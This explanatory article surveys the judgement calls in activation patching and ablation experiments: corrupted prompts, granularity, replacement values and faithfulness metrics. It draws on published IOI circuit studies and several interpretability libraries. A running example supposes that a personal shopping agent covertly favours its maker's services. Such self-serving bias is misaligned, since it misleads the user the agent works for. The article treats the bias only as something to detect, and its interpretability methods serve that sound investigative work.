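# Judgement calls in activation patching and ablation that interpretability software leaves to its users

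## The patching experiment and the choices that software leaves open

Activation patching and ablation are two ways of experimenting inside a neural network. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on one input, saves some of the numbers it computes along the way, and pastes them into a run on a different input to see how the output changes. In ablation, the researcher overwrites such numbers with something that carries less information, such as zeros or an average. Both techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out which algorithms a trained network has learned. Free software now does the copying and pasting for thousands of language models, but the researcher still has to decide what to copy, where to paste it and what to count as a result.

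Suppose that person runs a personal AI agent on their own computer to read their mail, compare prices and advise them on what to buy. They hold the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that define it, so they can look inside. They notice that the agent often recommends services from the company that trained it. Those services may happen to suit this user, or training may have left the model with a tendency to favour its maker. The agent's answers can't easily show which, since honest advice and self-serving advice can use the same words. Patching seems to offer a more direct test. The owner could change who profits from the recommendation, keep everything else the same, and see which parts of the network respond.

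Such a test takes little code with current libraries, but whether its result means anything depends on decisions the user has to make.

### What there is to patch

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all language models are transformers, which process the tokens in a stack of layers. A typical layer contains a set of attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. Patching experiments usually target these two kinds of component. A component's activation is the vector of numbers it computes, which, unlike the model's weights, changes from one input to the next.

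Components pass information to one another through the residual stream, a running sum at each token position. Every component adds its output to the sum, and later components read from it. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this literature, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and its residual stream holds 768 numbers at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes that token. Researchers often track the logit difference, the logit of one answer minus that of a rival answer.

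A circuit is a set of components, or of connections between them, that researchers claim is responsible for a behaviour. They usually test such a claim with another patching or ablation experiment, so doubts about the method also apply to the claimed circuits.

### Three runs

The standard experiment runs the model three times. Zhang and Nanda (2023) illustrate it with an example about two landmarks in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

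1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model "The Eiffel Tower is in", to which the right continuation is "Paris", and saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher gives it "The Colosseum is in" and records the output, which should favour "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the researcher gives it the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the activation of one component with the activation saved from the Eiffel Tower run.

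If the patched model moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carried something that distinguishes the two landmarks and that the rest of the model uses to choose a city. To put a number on the movement, Zhang and Nanda take the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" in each run and compute

$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

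An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. For example, if the logit difference were 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect would be 6 divided by 8, or 0.75. The researcher then repeats the patched run for every component of interest and plots the effects as a grid. In GPT-2 small, a sweep over all the attention heads takes 144 patched runs.

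The grid shows only what differs between the two prompts. To complete the sentence about the Eiffel Tower, a model has to register that the sentence calls for a fact, that the fact is a location, and that the tower is in Paris. The Colosseum prompt also calls for a location, so a component that handles only that request produces nearly the same activation in both runs, and swapping one activation for the other has almost no effect. The component can score near zero even if the model needs it to complete the sentence. The technique's great strength is that it lets a researcher isolate one step without understanding the others. But the choice of prompts also determines which steps the experiment can detect, even if the researcher did not intend it.

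*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) separates two uses of the experiment. In exploratory work, the researcher patches components one at a time to find candidates for a circuit. In confirmatory work, the researcher already has a circuit in mind and patches many components at once to check that the circuit covers everything the task needs. The code for the two can look almost the same, but they support different conclusions. A strong effect from a single component in an exploratory sweep doesn't establish that the researcher has found the mechanism.

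### Indirect objects

Most of the methodological studies use the same test case, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle to", a competent model continues with "Mary". The right answer is the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues (2023) worked out by hand how GPT-2 small does this, and the circuit they found consists of several groups of attention heads.

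Duplicate token heads are active at the second "John", where they attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces later heads' attention to "John". Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. On 500 IOI prompts, Zhang and Nanda found that the name movers' attention from the last token to the indirect object averaged 0.58 out of 1. Negative name movers instead lower the logit of the name they attend to, so a search only for components that help would miss them.

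To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues kept its heads at the positions where the circuit uses them and replaced other heads' activations with averages. The model then recovered 87% of its original logit difference between the right and wrong names. Scores like this measure faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour with everything outside the circuit ablated.

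The three-run experiment does not find this circuit by itself. Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary" to make the corrupted prompt, patched one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. With logit difference as the metric, the sweep detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three main name movers, although the name movers write the answer. Every head it detected belonged to the published circuit. Zhang and Nanda concluded that finding the full circuit also requires path patching, a more selective form of the technique, and "extensive manual inspection". A library can provide path patching more easily than it can automate the inspection.

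### What the libraries provide

TransformerLens, nnsight and pyvene are widely used open-source libraries for this work, and they differ in which tasks they handle and which they leave to the user.

TransformerLens goes furthest towards a ready-made experiment. Larson (2026) announced the current major version in *TransformerLens 3.0* on 17 April 2026. Earlier versions rewrote each supported model inside the library, so support for new models lagged. The new version keeps the original implementation from Hugging Face, the main public repository of models, and attaches uniform access points to it. Users can save, edit, remove or replace any activation through these access points as the model runs. At release, the new version covered 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

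TransformerLens also has a patching module, *transformer_lens.patching*, with functions that run a whole sweep in one call. One of them patches the output, query, key, value and attention pattern of every head, which takes 720 patched runs in GPT-2 small. It takes four arguments: the model, the tokens of the corrupted prompt, the saved activations of the clean run, and a metric, which is a function that turns the model's logits into a single number. The last three depend on the user's judgement, because the user has to write both the clean and corrupted prompts and decide what counts as success. The documentation gives one practical hint about the corrupted prompt, that "it helps a lot" if it has the same number of tokens as the clean one.

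Version 3.0 also changed a default that can alter an experiment's results without the user intending it. Earlier versions rearranged a model's weights on loading into an equivalent form that is easier to analyse. The new loader leaves the weights as they are unless the user calls the function `enable_compatibility_mode`, a difference that TransformerLens' migration guide describes as "the biggest behavioral change". Both forms make the same predictions, but their activations differ. One of the rearrangements moves a constant, the value bias, from the individual attention heads to the layer as a whole. Setting a head's activation to zero then removes the constant in the raw model but not in the rearranged one, so the same zero ablation on the same model can give different results.

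In nnsight (version 0.8.4, 23 November 2026), the user writes the intervention as ordinary Python. Inside a marked block of code, the user can read, change or save any internal value of the model, and the library applies the changes while the model runs. It works with any model built in PyTorch, the standard framework for neural networks, and can send the experiment to remote machines when the model is too large for the user's own. The library is very general, and so provides no guidance on method. The first example in its documentation takes the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and sets the output of GPT-2's first layer to zero. The output of a GPT-2 layer is the entire residual stream, so this erases everything the model has computed about the prompt. The example demonstrates the syntax but would be uninformative as an experiment, because any model fails once it has lost its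 input. A newcomer who copied the line to test "whether layer 0 matters" would see a dramatic effect and get no error message.

The third library, pyvene, describes an experiment as a configuration. *Introduction to pyvene* (Wu, 2024) defines the "base" as the example on which the user intervenes and the "source" as the example that supplies the replacement. The user names a component, a unit such as the token position, the exact locations, and a type of intervention. The available types include plain swaps, zeros, noise, addition, subtraction and several interventions with trainable parameters. None is called mean ablation, but a user can calculate an average and supply it as a fixed vector, after deciding which prompts to average over. If the user specifies nothing, pyvene swaps the first layer's output at one token position, a default that keeps the program from crashing and should not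 be taken as a recommendation.

The example code in *What is activation patching?*, from the smaller library graphpatch, records the clean activation and pastes it into the corrupted run. It ends by calling `evaluate_intervention`, a function that the example doesn't define and the user has to write.

### Seven choices

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the most systematic list of the choices a researcher must make before testing a circuit. There are six: the granularity of the analysis, the type of component to ablate, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction, and whether to ablate the circuit or its complement.

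Granularity is the size of the pieces the researcher divides the model into. The pieces can be whole layers, heads and MLPs, the separate query, key and value inputs of a head, single neurons, or "features", which are directions in activation space that a separate algorithm has extracted. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream, which is coarse, and then moving to finer pieces. The order affects how to interpret the results as well as how much compute they take. The residual stream at a given layer and position is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote there, so a strong effect from patching it shows where the information is but not which component put it there.

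Apart from a component's size, a researcher also chooses its type, which can be a node, an edge or a branch. Patching a node replaces a component's output for every later component that reads it. Patching an edge replaces the output for only one of those components. A branch is a complete route from input to output. Branches give the most specific evidence, but their number grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues left them out of their experiments.

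Heimersheim and Nanda describe two mechanisms that look identical when a researcher patches nodes. In one, component A influences the output only through component B. In the other, A writes to the output directly, while B reads A and strengthens or cancels its signal. The researcher can distinguish them only by patching the direct connection from A to the output. For the agent's owner, that could be the difference between a component that produces biased advice and one that merely adjusts how strongly the model states it.

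Researchers can replace an activation with zeros, noise, a mean, or an activation from another prompt. These options differ in how much information they destroy and how far they push the model from its normal range.

Token position matters because a head may be useful at one word but not at the others. A circuit can include a head only at the second "John", and someone testing the circuit can either apply that restriction or ignore it.

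The remaining two entries are direction and set. The researcher can start from a clean run and remove information, or start from a corrupted run and restore it, and can do either to the circuit or to its complement, meaning everything outside the circuit. Each of the four combinations comes with its own prediction:

- If the researcher removes the circuit from a clean run, the model should lose the ability.
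- If the researcher restores the circuit in a corrupted run, the ability should come back.
- If the researcher removes the complement from a clean run, the ability should survive.
- If the researcher restores the complement in a corrupted run, the model should go on failing.

Restoring the circuit and removing the complement can both be used to test whether the circuit is enough, but removing the complement is the stricter test. As Miller and colleagues point out, pasting clean activations into the circuit during a corrupted run can let the clean signal leak out through connections that the circuit does not include, whereas corrupting the complement connection by connection during a clean run keeps the signal inside the circuit.

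Miller and colleagues add the metric to these six choices. Published studies have used the logit difference, the share of prompts on which the right answer ranks near the top, the distance between two probability distributions, and task-specific scores.

The options that Miller and colleagues list as examples give 384 combinations, even without counting the choice of metric. Some of these make no sense, because zeros can't restore a signal, but many remain. The choice of corrupted prompt is only implicit in the replacement value, although it can completely change the question being tested.

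Miller and colleagues then sorted seven published studies by the six choices, and no two used the same method. Vig and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias. Meng and colleagues (2022) studied factual recall in a paper known as ROME. Wang and colleagues (2023) found the IOI circuit. Conmy and colleagues (2023) built ACDC, an automated search for circuits. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) explained how a small model completes the documentation strings of Python functions. Hanna and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 judges which of two numbers is greater, and Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays.

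| Study | Granularity | Component type | Replacement value | Token positions | Direction | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues, gender bias | Heads, neurons | Node | Clean activation | All | Restore | Circuit |
| Meng and colleagues, ROME | Layers | Node | Clean activation | Specific | Restore | Circuit |
| Wang and colleagues, IOI | Heads | Node to evaluate, path to discover | Mean | Specific | Remove | Complement |
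| Conmy and colleagues, ACDC | Heads, MLPs | Edge | Corrupted activation | All | Remove | Complement |
| Heimersheim and Janiak, docstrings | Heads | Node | Clean activation | All to evaluate, specific to discover | Restore | Circuit |
| Hanna and colleagues, greater-than | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupted activation | All | Remove | Complement |
| Nanda and colleagues, sports | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupted activation | Specific | Remove | Complement |

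Some of this variety is harmless, because the seven groups had different questions. A group that wants to know which layer stores a fact has no reason to copy the method of a group that prunes connections. A few rows are also similar. The greater-than and sports studies, for example, differ only in token positions. The table alone doesn't show that any of the results are fragile.

The evidence for fragility comes from a second exercise, in which Miller and colleagues kept the model and the circuit fixed and varied the test. Wang and colleagues had specified the IOI circuit as a set of edges but evaluated it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores rose substantially. With edge ablation at the specified token positions, the closest match to what Wang and colleagues had hypothesised, the median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the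 circuit alone prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does, so the ablation must have removed something that normally weakens the preference. The scores consistently fell when Miller and colleagues ablated at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies. Had Wang and colleagues started with one of the other methods, they might have trusted their circuit less or drawn its boundary elsewhere.

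Miller and colleagues think two of the choices have a right answer. A researcher who specifies a circuit as edges should test it with edge ablations, and one who specifies token positions should test it at those positions. A program could enforce both rules, because they only require the test to match the claim. For the other choices, they find that "there often isn't a clearly correct methodology", since the method partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. They also released a library, AutoCircuit, which patches edges efficiently and offers zero ablation, mean ablation and resample ablation, which replaces an activation with one from another prompt. The library makes all of these options easy to run but leaves the choice between them to the user.

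### Tacit expertise

Experienced researchers make these choices fairly well, but newcomers with the same software often don't. The skill they lack is usually called tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how. The sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing in laboratories. In the early 1970s he followed British groups that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. No group managed it from written descriptions alone, and those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

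Collins later drew a distinction that fits interpretability better than Polanyi's remark does. He separated knowledge that resists being put into words from what he called relational tacit knowledge, which could be written down but stays tacit because of how people deal with one another. An expert may keep it private, or not realise that the reader lacks it.

In activation patching, tacit expertise is the skill in designing and interpreting experiments that practitioners have and the software does not supply. This definition is deliberately wider than Polanyi's, because it includes skill that has been written down but not built into the code. Much of what an agent's owner would need is skill of this kind. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote their guide from their own experience with the technique. The forum version, *how to use and interpret activation patching*, warns that measuring a patch's effect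 by probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and understates them elsewhere. The warning is public, but a patching function runs the same way for users who have never read it.

Some of the skill remains unwritten or exists only as examples. In one of Zhang and Nanda's sweeps, a duplicate token head known as 0.10 (layer 0, head 10) appeared to harm performance. They knew from earlier work that this head ought to help, so they distrusted the measurement. They plotted what the head was attending to and found that their way of corrupting the prompt had largely destroyed its normal behaviour. A written rule to investigate results with the wrong sign would help only users who know the circuit well enough to tell which sign is wrong, and nobody has that knowledge yet for a new model and a new behaviour. The maintainers of TransformerLens seem to recognise the problem. Their introduction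 to the library refers beginners to outside tutorials with exercises and solutions, and to video recordings of Nanda doing research, which are about as close as a download can get to watching a researcher work in person.

AI assistants may also narrow the gap. The developers of nnsight distribute instruction packages that coding agents such as Claude Code can install, so that the agent has current information about the library and can write the intervention. A capable assistant has probably also encountered the published advice on patching. It could pass that advice on to a user who asks for a sound experiment, but it may leave the advice out if the user asks only for code that patches the model.

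## What to put in place of an activation

When a researcher ablates a component, later layers process the replacement values as if the component had computed them. No set of values inherently represents a component's absence, so the researcher has to choose one. That choice affects how important the component looks and which components end up in a circuit.

Researchers usually replace an activation with zeros, a mean or an activation from another prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) adds a fourth option, a constant trained to harm the model's performance as little as possible. In the comparison of these four options, $A(x)$ is the component's activation on prompt $x$, and $M_A(x, a)$ is the model's output on $x$ when the researcher sets that activation to $a$. $D$ is a reference set of prompts, and $X'$ is a prompt drawn from it at random.

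| Ablation | Output of the ablated model | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $M_A(x, 0)$ | Everything the component computed | Nothing |
| Mean | $M_A(x, \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}[A(X')])$ | Whatever varies across the reference prompts | Whatever is constant across them |
| Resample | $M_A(x, A(X'))$ | The same, but another prompt's version takes its place | Whatever is constant across them |
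| Optimal | $M_A(x, a^*)$ | Everything specific to the prompt | A fixed vector, trained on the reference prompts |

The optimal constant is the one that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest, on average, to those of the full model $M$:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that measures how far apart two predictions are.

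Mean ablation and resampling remove information that varies across the reference set and keep information that is constant. If the set consists of IOI sentences, which all call for a name as the next word, both methods keep the part of an activation that represents "a name comes next" and remove the part that identifies which name. Zero ablation removes both parts. If the reference set is ordinary text, mean ablation also removes most of the "name comes next" signal, because ordinary text usually calls for something else. Two studies that both report "mean ablation" can therefore have removed different information.

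In resample ablation, the researcher can draw the other prompt at random or match it to the original, for example by keeping an IOI sentence and changing its names. The matched version is ordinary activation patching from a corrupted prompt. Li and Janson call it counterfactual ablation and class it as only a partial ablation, because the replacement still depends on the original prompt $x$ and can carry information about it. They also class Gaussian noise as partial, because it blurs a signal without fully removing it.

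### Deletion and spoofing

A constructed example shows how much the replacement can matter. A component outputs 4 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half. A later layer subtracts 3 and uses the result as the logit difference between "yes" and "no", so an output of 4 gives +1 and an output of 2 gives −1. The right answer is "yes" when the component outputs 4 and "no" when it outputs 2. The logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the logit difference in favour of the right answer.

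| Ablation | Value the later layer receives | Loss when the answer is "yes" | Loss when the answer is "no" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 or 2, as computed | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Mean | 3 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Resample | 4 or 2, at random | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Zero | 0 | 3.05 | 0.05 | 1.55 |

All three ablations remove the same information, namely whether the component's output was 4 or 2. Their average losses differ only because the replacements also add information of their own.

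Li and Janson call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Deletion means losing the activation's information about the prompt. Spoofing means inserting false information, which may lead the model to treat the prompt as a different one or to process it in a way that it never processed any training input. Mean ablation in the example is pure deletion: the later layer receives 3, the logit difference is 0, and the model favours neither answer. Resampling supplies the wrong prompt's value half of the time. Zero ablation produces a logit difference of −3 on every prompt, which is a "no" three times as strong as any the model normally gives and is wrong on half of the prompts.

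Spoofing can raise the loss by arbitrarily more than deletion does. In Li and Janson's example, a classifier is certain of the correct answer on each of two inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Deleting the component's information should leave the classifier at even odds, with a loss of log 2, but spoofing it with the other input's activation makes the classifier certain of the wrong answer, with an infinite loss.

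This also makes the usual warning about off-distribution activations more precise. Components' activations largely determine one another, so almost any intervention creates a combination that the model never produces on its own. Li and Janson argue that such a combination is harmless if later layers respond to the replacement as they would to the original. An activation taken from a real prompt can be normal in itself and still pass misleading information to the rest of the model.

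### The least damaging constant

The optimal constant always gives the smallest loss gap (the ablated model's loss minus the full model's) among methods whose replacement does not depend on the prompt. The proof is short. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the researcher inserts the same value $a$ on every prompt. Zero and mean ablation each insert one value, so their losses are $g(0)$ and $g$ of the mean. Random resampling inserts a mixture of values, and its loss is the average of $g$ over that mixture. An average can't be lower than the lowest value it includes, so

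$$\mathbb{E}_a[g(a)] \;\ge\; \min_a g(a) = g(a^*)$$

In the example, $g(3)$ is 0.69, $g(2)$ and $g(4)$ are both 0.81, and $g(0)$ is 1.55. The optimal constant is 3, which is also the mean here. Li and Janson attribute any loss above the optimum to spoofing, because the optimal constant gives the model no more information about the prompt than other constants do. By this accounting, zero ablation raises the loss by 1.24, with 0.38 from deletion and 0.86 from spoofing.

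The mean is the best constant replacement if later layers respond linearly to the component and the loss is squared error, but neither condition usually holds in a transformer. Suppose a component outputs 2 on half the prompts and 4 on the other half, and the later layer uses only the output's distance from 3. That distance is always 1, so the component's variation makes no difference and ablating it should do no damage. Resampling correctly shows no effect, as does an optimal constant of 2 or 4. The mean gives a distance of 0, which never occurs when the model runs normally, and a user could mistake the resulting damage for evidence that the variation matters.

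To see how large these effects are in a real model, Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLPs separately on the IOI task.

| | Zero | Mean | Random resample | Matched prompt | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
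| Rank correlation with matched prompt | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

By this accounting, about nine tenths of the effect that zero ablation measures for the median component is spoofing. Zero ablation also ranks the components quite differently from the matched-prompt method, so rescaling its scores would not fix the problem. The matched prompt and the optimal constant give nearly the same result for the median component, but their average gaps differ by a factor of eight. A minority of components must account for that difference. They probably include some that carry the names, because a patch from a prompt with other names inserts the wrong names.

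The proof shows which constant gives the smallest gap, but not that the smallest gap is the right measure of importance. A trained constant might help the model in a way that the original component never did. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method "may elicit mechanisms that were not previously used". They think this is unlikely on complex tasks, because a model that kept many spare mechanisms would waste capacity. This is a bigger concern when a researcher ablates everything outside a circuit at once, because the test then includes thousands of trained numbers.

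Li and Janson's results on circuits can be read both ways. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-built IOI circuit had a gap only 29% smaller. With the other ablation methods, automated searches found circuits with fewer connections than the hand-built one and gaps 84–85% smaller. Li and Janson conclude that the hand-built circuit was nearly right and that spoofing had lowered its scores. That is plausible, given how carefully researchers had studied the circuit. But optimal ablation is by construction the most lenient test, so a good score under it is weaker evidence than the same score under resampling.

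Optimal constants also take more work. No formula gives $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They have to train a new constant for each component and task, and the result is an approximation to the optimum in the proof.

### The IOI circuit under other replacements

Wang and colleagues got their score of 87% for the IOI circuit by replacing activations with averages over prompts that use the same sentence templates but three unrelated names, so that no name is the right answer. When Miller and colleagues used activations from individual prompts of this kind instead of averages, the scores were systematically lower, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated nodes. Scores across all the reasonable methods they tried ranged from below 0% to above 100%. A negative score means that the circuit on its own ranks the wrong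 name above the right one.

Much of that range came from the choice between nodes and edges and the choice of token positions, rather than from the replacement value. But mean ablation also required choosing how many prompts to average, and the score rose steadily with that number. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template.

The effect of the replacement is clearer in the sports study, where Pythia-2.8B has three possible answers: football, basketball and baseball. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, it picked the right sport about a third of the time, as random guessing would. With resample ablation its accuracy was 0%, because each corrupted prompt named an athlete from a different sport and the patch carried that sport into the answer. The circuit also scored 0%. A score below chance shows that the replacement was supplying wrong answers, so it does not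 show that the circuit is irrelevant to the task. Nor does the result refute the original researchers, who wanted to locate where recall happens and had not claimed a complete circuit.

### A circuit known in advance

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so it is hard to tell which of two ablation methods is mistaken. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so they knew the model's mechanism from the program.

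The main example, X-Proportion, computes at each position the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. The compiled model has two layers, each with one attention head and an MLP, but between the input and the output it uses only the first MLP and the second attention head.

One connection runs directly from the input to the second attention head. The head uses only the positional encoding from it, which marks where each token stands in the sequence. Position 3 has the same encoding whether the character there is an "x" or a "w". Resampling the connection therefore puts in a replacement with the same positional information, so the output stays the same and the connection seems unnecessary. Zeroing it removes the positional information, and the model fails. The "true" circuit thus includes the connection under zero ablation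 and omits it under resample ablation, even though researchers know the program exactly.

Conmy and colleagues, who built ACDC, tested three automated search methods on this model. The searches used resample ablation or approximations to it, but the answer key listed the edges that are necessary under zero ablation, so all three appeared to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues later adapted two of the searches to work on edges and scored all three against the resample-ablation circuit, which all three recovered perfectly.

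Either answer key can be right. The positional connection belongs if the task includes tracking position, and the researcher has to decide whether it does before the experiment can produce a meaningful result.

### Conflicting advice

Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting a prompt by replacing some of its tokens, and Li and Janson list Heimersheim and Nanda among those who also favour patching from matched prompts. When two prompts share nearly all their words, the patched activation fits well with the activations around it, so contradictory signals disrupt the model less. But someone has to devise a good match for every task, which may be impossible for broad behaviours, and two researchers may choose different matches.

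*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to prefer the mean to an activation from a matched prompt. The OpenAI team trained small models on Python code with most of the weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, freezing everything outside the circuit at its mean over the pretraining data. In one task, the model must continue a variable name with `.add` if the program created the variable as a set, or with `+=` if it created a string. Both prompts in a matched pair use the same variable name, though the name differs between pairs. Patching from one prompt to its partner leaves the name intact, so the resulting circuit can omit the part that copies the name to where the model needs it. Mean ablation removes the name,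 so the circuit must include that part.

Gao and colleagues report that in early experiments patching made good scores much easier to get but produced unsatisfying circuits. They give no numbers for this comparison, so the variable-name example is the stronger evidence, and it depends only on what the paired prompts share. The advantage of mean ablation comes as much from the broad reference set as from averaging, because a mean over prompts that all used the same variable name would have preserved the name too.

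The mean also has critics. The developers of causal scrubbing, a stricter way to test claims about circuits, object that averages can push a model off-distribution, have unpredictable effects and remove variation the model needs. Gao and colleagues reply that unnatural activations usually harm performance and so should make a circuit look worse than it is. They also checked that ablating the circuit itself destroys performance. But they concede that replacing irrelevant nodes with any value seen in pretraining is a stricter test, and that it was much harder for their circuits to pass.

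Their reply works for ablating everything outside a circuit, because extra damage lowers the score and makes the test conservative. It fails for the more common experiment of ablating one component to see whether it matters, because the extra damage makes the component look more important than it is. A sweep with zero ablation easily misleads newcomers for the same reason.

Zero ablation still has a clear meaning in engineering. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out that components write to the residual stream by addition, so zeroing one is equivalent to deleting it, while mean-ablating it leaves a fixed bias term in its place. They removed components from GPT-2 small one at a time, starting at the last layer, whenever removal changed the predictions by less than a set threshold.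 At the same threshold, zero ablation generally kept more components, and its results varied more between runs. When the task was completing three-letter acronyms, zero ablation could shrink the model by only about 20% before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, a model that was 33% smaller and kept two attention heads and all its MLPs got every validation example right.

Mean ablation also gives the same result whether or not TransformerLens has moved the value bias from the heads into the layer's constant, whereas zeroing a head does not. With mean ablation, the bias is kept either as part of the head's average or as part of that constant. Zero is a neutral value only if training made it one. Dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of a network during training, can do this, but Li and Janson note that it also tends to make the model spread each task over many components, which makes the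 components harder to interpret.

### When the choice changes little

Some conclusions are less sensitive to the choice of replacement. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used zero ablation to study six tasks in five models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. They found that circuits made of attention heads and MLPs are barely specific to their tasks, since ablating one task's circuit hurts an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, but few of their neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next.

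They then repeated the ablations with means taken over the target task's corrupted prompts. For circuits of heads and MLPs, the accuracy drops under the two sets of means had a correlation of 0.97. The extra damage from ablating a task's own circuit, compared with other tasks' circuits, rose from 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points for these circuits with one method of finding circuits and from 5.4 to 6.9 with another. For neuron circuits, it rose from 29.4 to 36.1 points and from 26.8 to 30.7. The contrast between the two kinds of circuit therefore became slightly larger. Individual results changed more. In the two Llama models, one measure of how much the neuron circuits matter fell from 0.48 to 0.39 and from 0.49 to 0.36.

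The main findings probably held up because they are comparisons. Li and Subramani ablated a task's own circuit and other tasks' circuits in the same way, so much of the damage caused by the replacement itself cancels out. They changed only the test and kept the circuits they had already found, so the result doesn't show that a search based on mean ablation would have selected the same components. An owner can reuse the design with little work by comparing the suspected component with others of the same type, using two replacement values.

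### Details inside a single method

Even after choosing a replacement value, the user has to decide how to treat different token positions, and a function call can hide those decisions. Researchers usually calculate a separate mean for each position. If prompts differ in length, few of them reach the last positions, and at the end of the longest prompt the "mean" may be that prompt's own activation, so substituting it removes nothing. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all the positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. They also exclude the first position from zero ablation. It holds a padding token that is identical in every prompt, and attention heads often attend to it when nothing else is relevant, so zeroing it would disrupt part of the model's computation without removing any information about the prompt.

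Resampling has the same difficulty with length. *reward-lens* (2026) is a library for inspecting reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It copies activations only at positions both texts have, so the end of a longer text keeps its original activations. Users choose among three patching modes, with a warning that zero ablation in particular can produce off-distribution activations.

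### Matching the value to the question

Miller and colleagues say the choice depends on what the researcher wants the circuit to explain. They recommend zero ablation if the IOI circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name next, and mean ablation if it should explain only how the model picks the right name once it is going to output one. But zero ablation causes so much spoofing that a mean over ordinary text, which also removes most of what IOI prompts have in common, is often better for the first purpose.

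A matched prompt is best for finding what responds to one specific difference, as long as the user doesn't mistake the result for the whole mechanism. The optimal constant is suited to measuring how well the model could do without a component's information. If even the best constant causes a large loss, the component was supplying information about the individual prompt that the rest of the model could not replace.

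The owner of the shopping agent could miss a component whose activation stays the same across shopping prompts. Suppose training left the agent with a component that pushes towards its maker's services whenever the conversation turns to shopping, regardless of who would profit. Patching between two shopping prompts that differ only in who profits would show no effect at that component, because its activation is the same in both. Replacing the activation with its mean over shopping prompts would also preserve the push. To remove it, the owner needs to take the mean over a reference set in which the push is usually absent, such as the agent's conversations about other topics. That ablation would also remove whatever else the component contributes to shopping advice, so a change in the recommendation would be a reason to look more closely at the component but would not by itself prove disloyalty.

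## Choosing the corrupted prompt

Activation patching finds the components that handle the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts, and misses those that handle only what the prompts share. For example, if a shopping agent always favours its maker, a patch between two shopping prompts would miss this bias because it is present in both.

Because of the same limit, one clean prompt can be used in several precise experiments. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where the model represents the language of the prompt. Patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark and recalls the city. Patching between prompts that end with "in the city of" and "in the country of" locates the part of the model that determines which fact about the Colosseum it recalls.

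### What the IOI contrasts trace

Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an IOI sentence in which the names appear in the order "John and Mary … John", and each changes only the names.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | The names, but not the pattern of repetition | Where the model represents the names themselves |
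| John and Mary … Mary | The repeated name, so the answer is now "John", the first name | The value and position of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Mary | The repeated name and the order, so the answer is now "John", still the second name | The value of the indirect object, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | The fact that a name is repeated at all |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Every name, and no name occurs twice | All the components relevant to the task |

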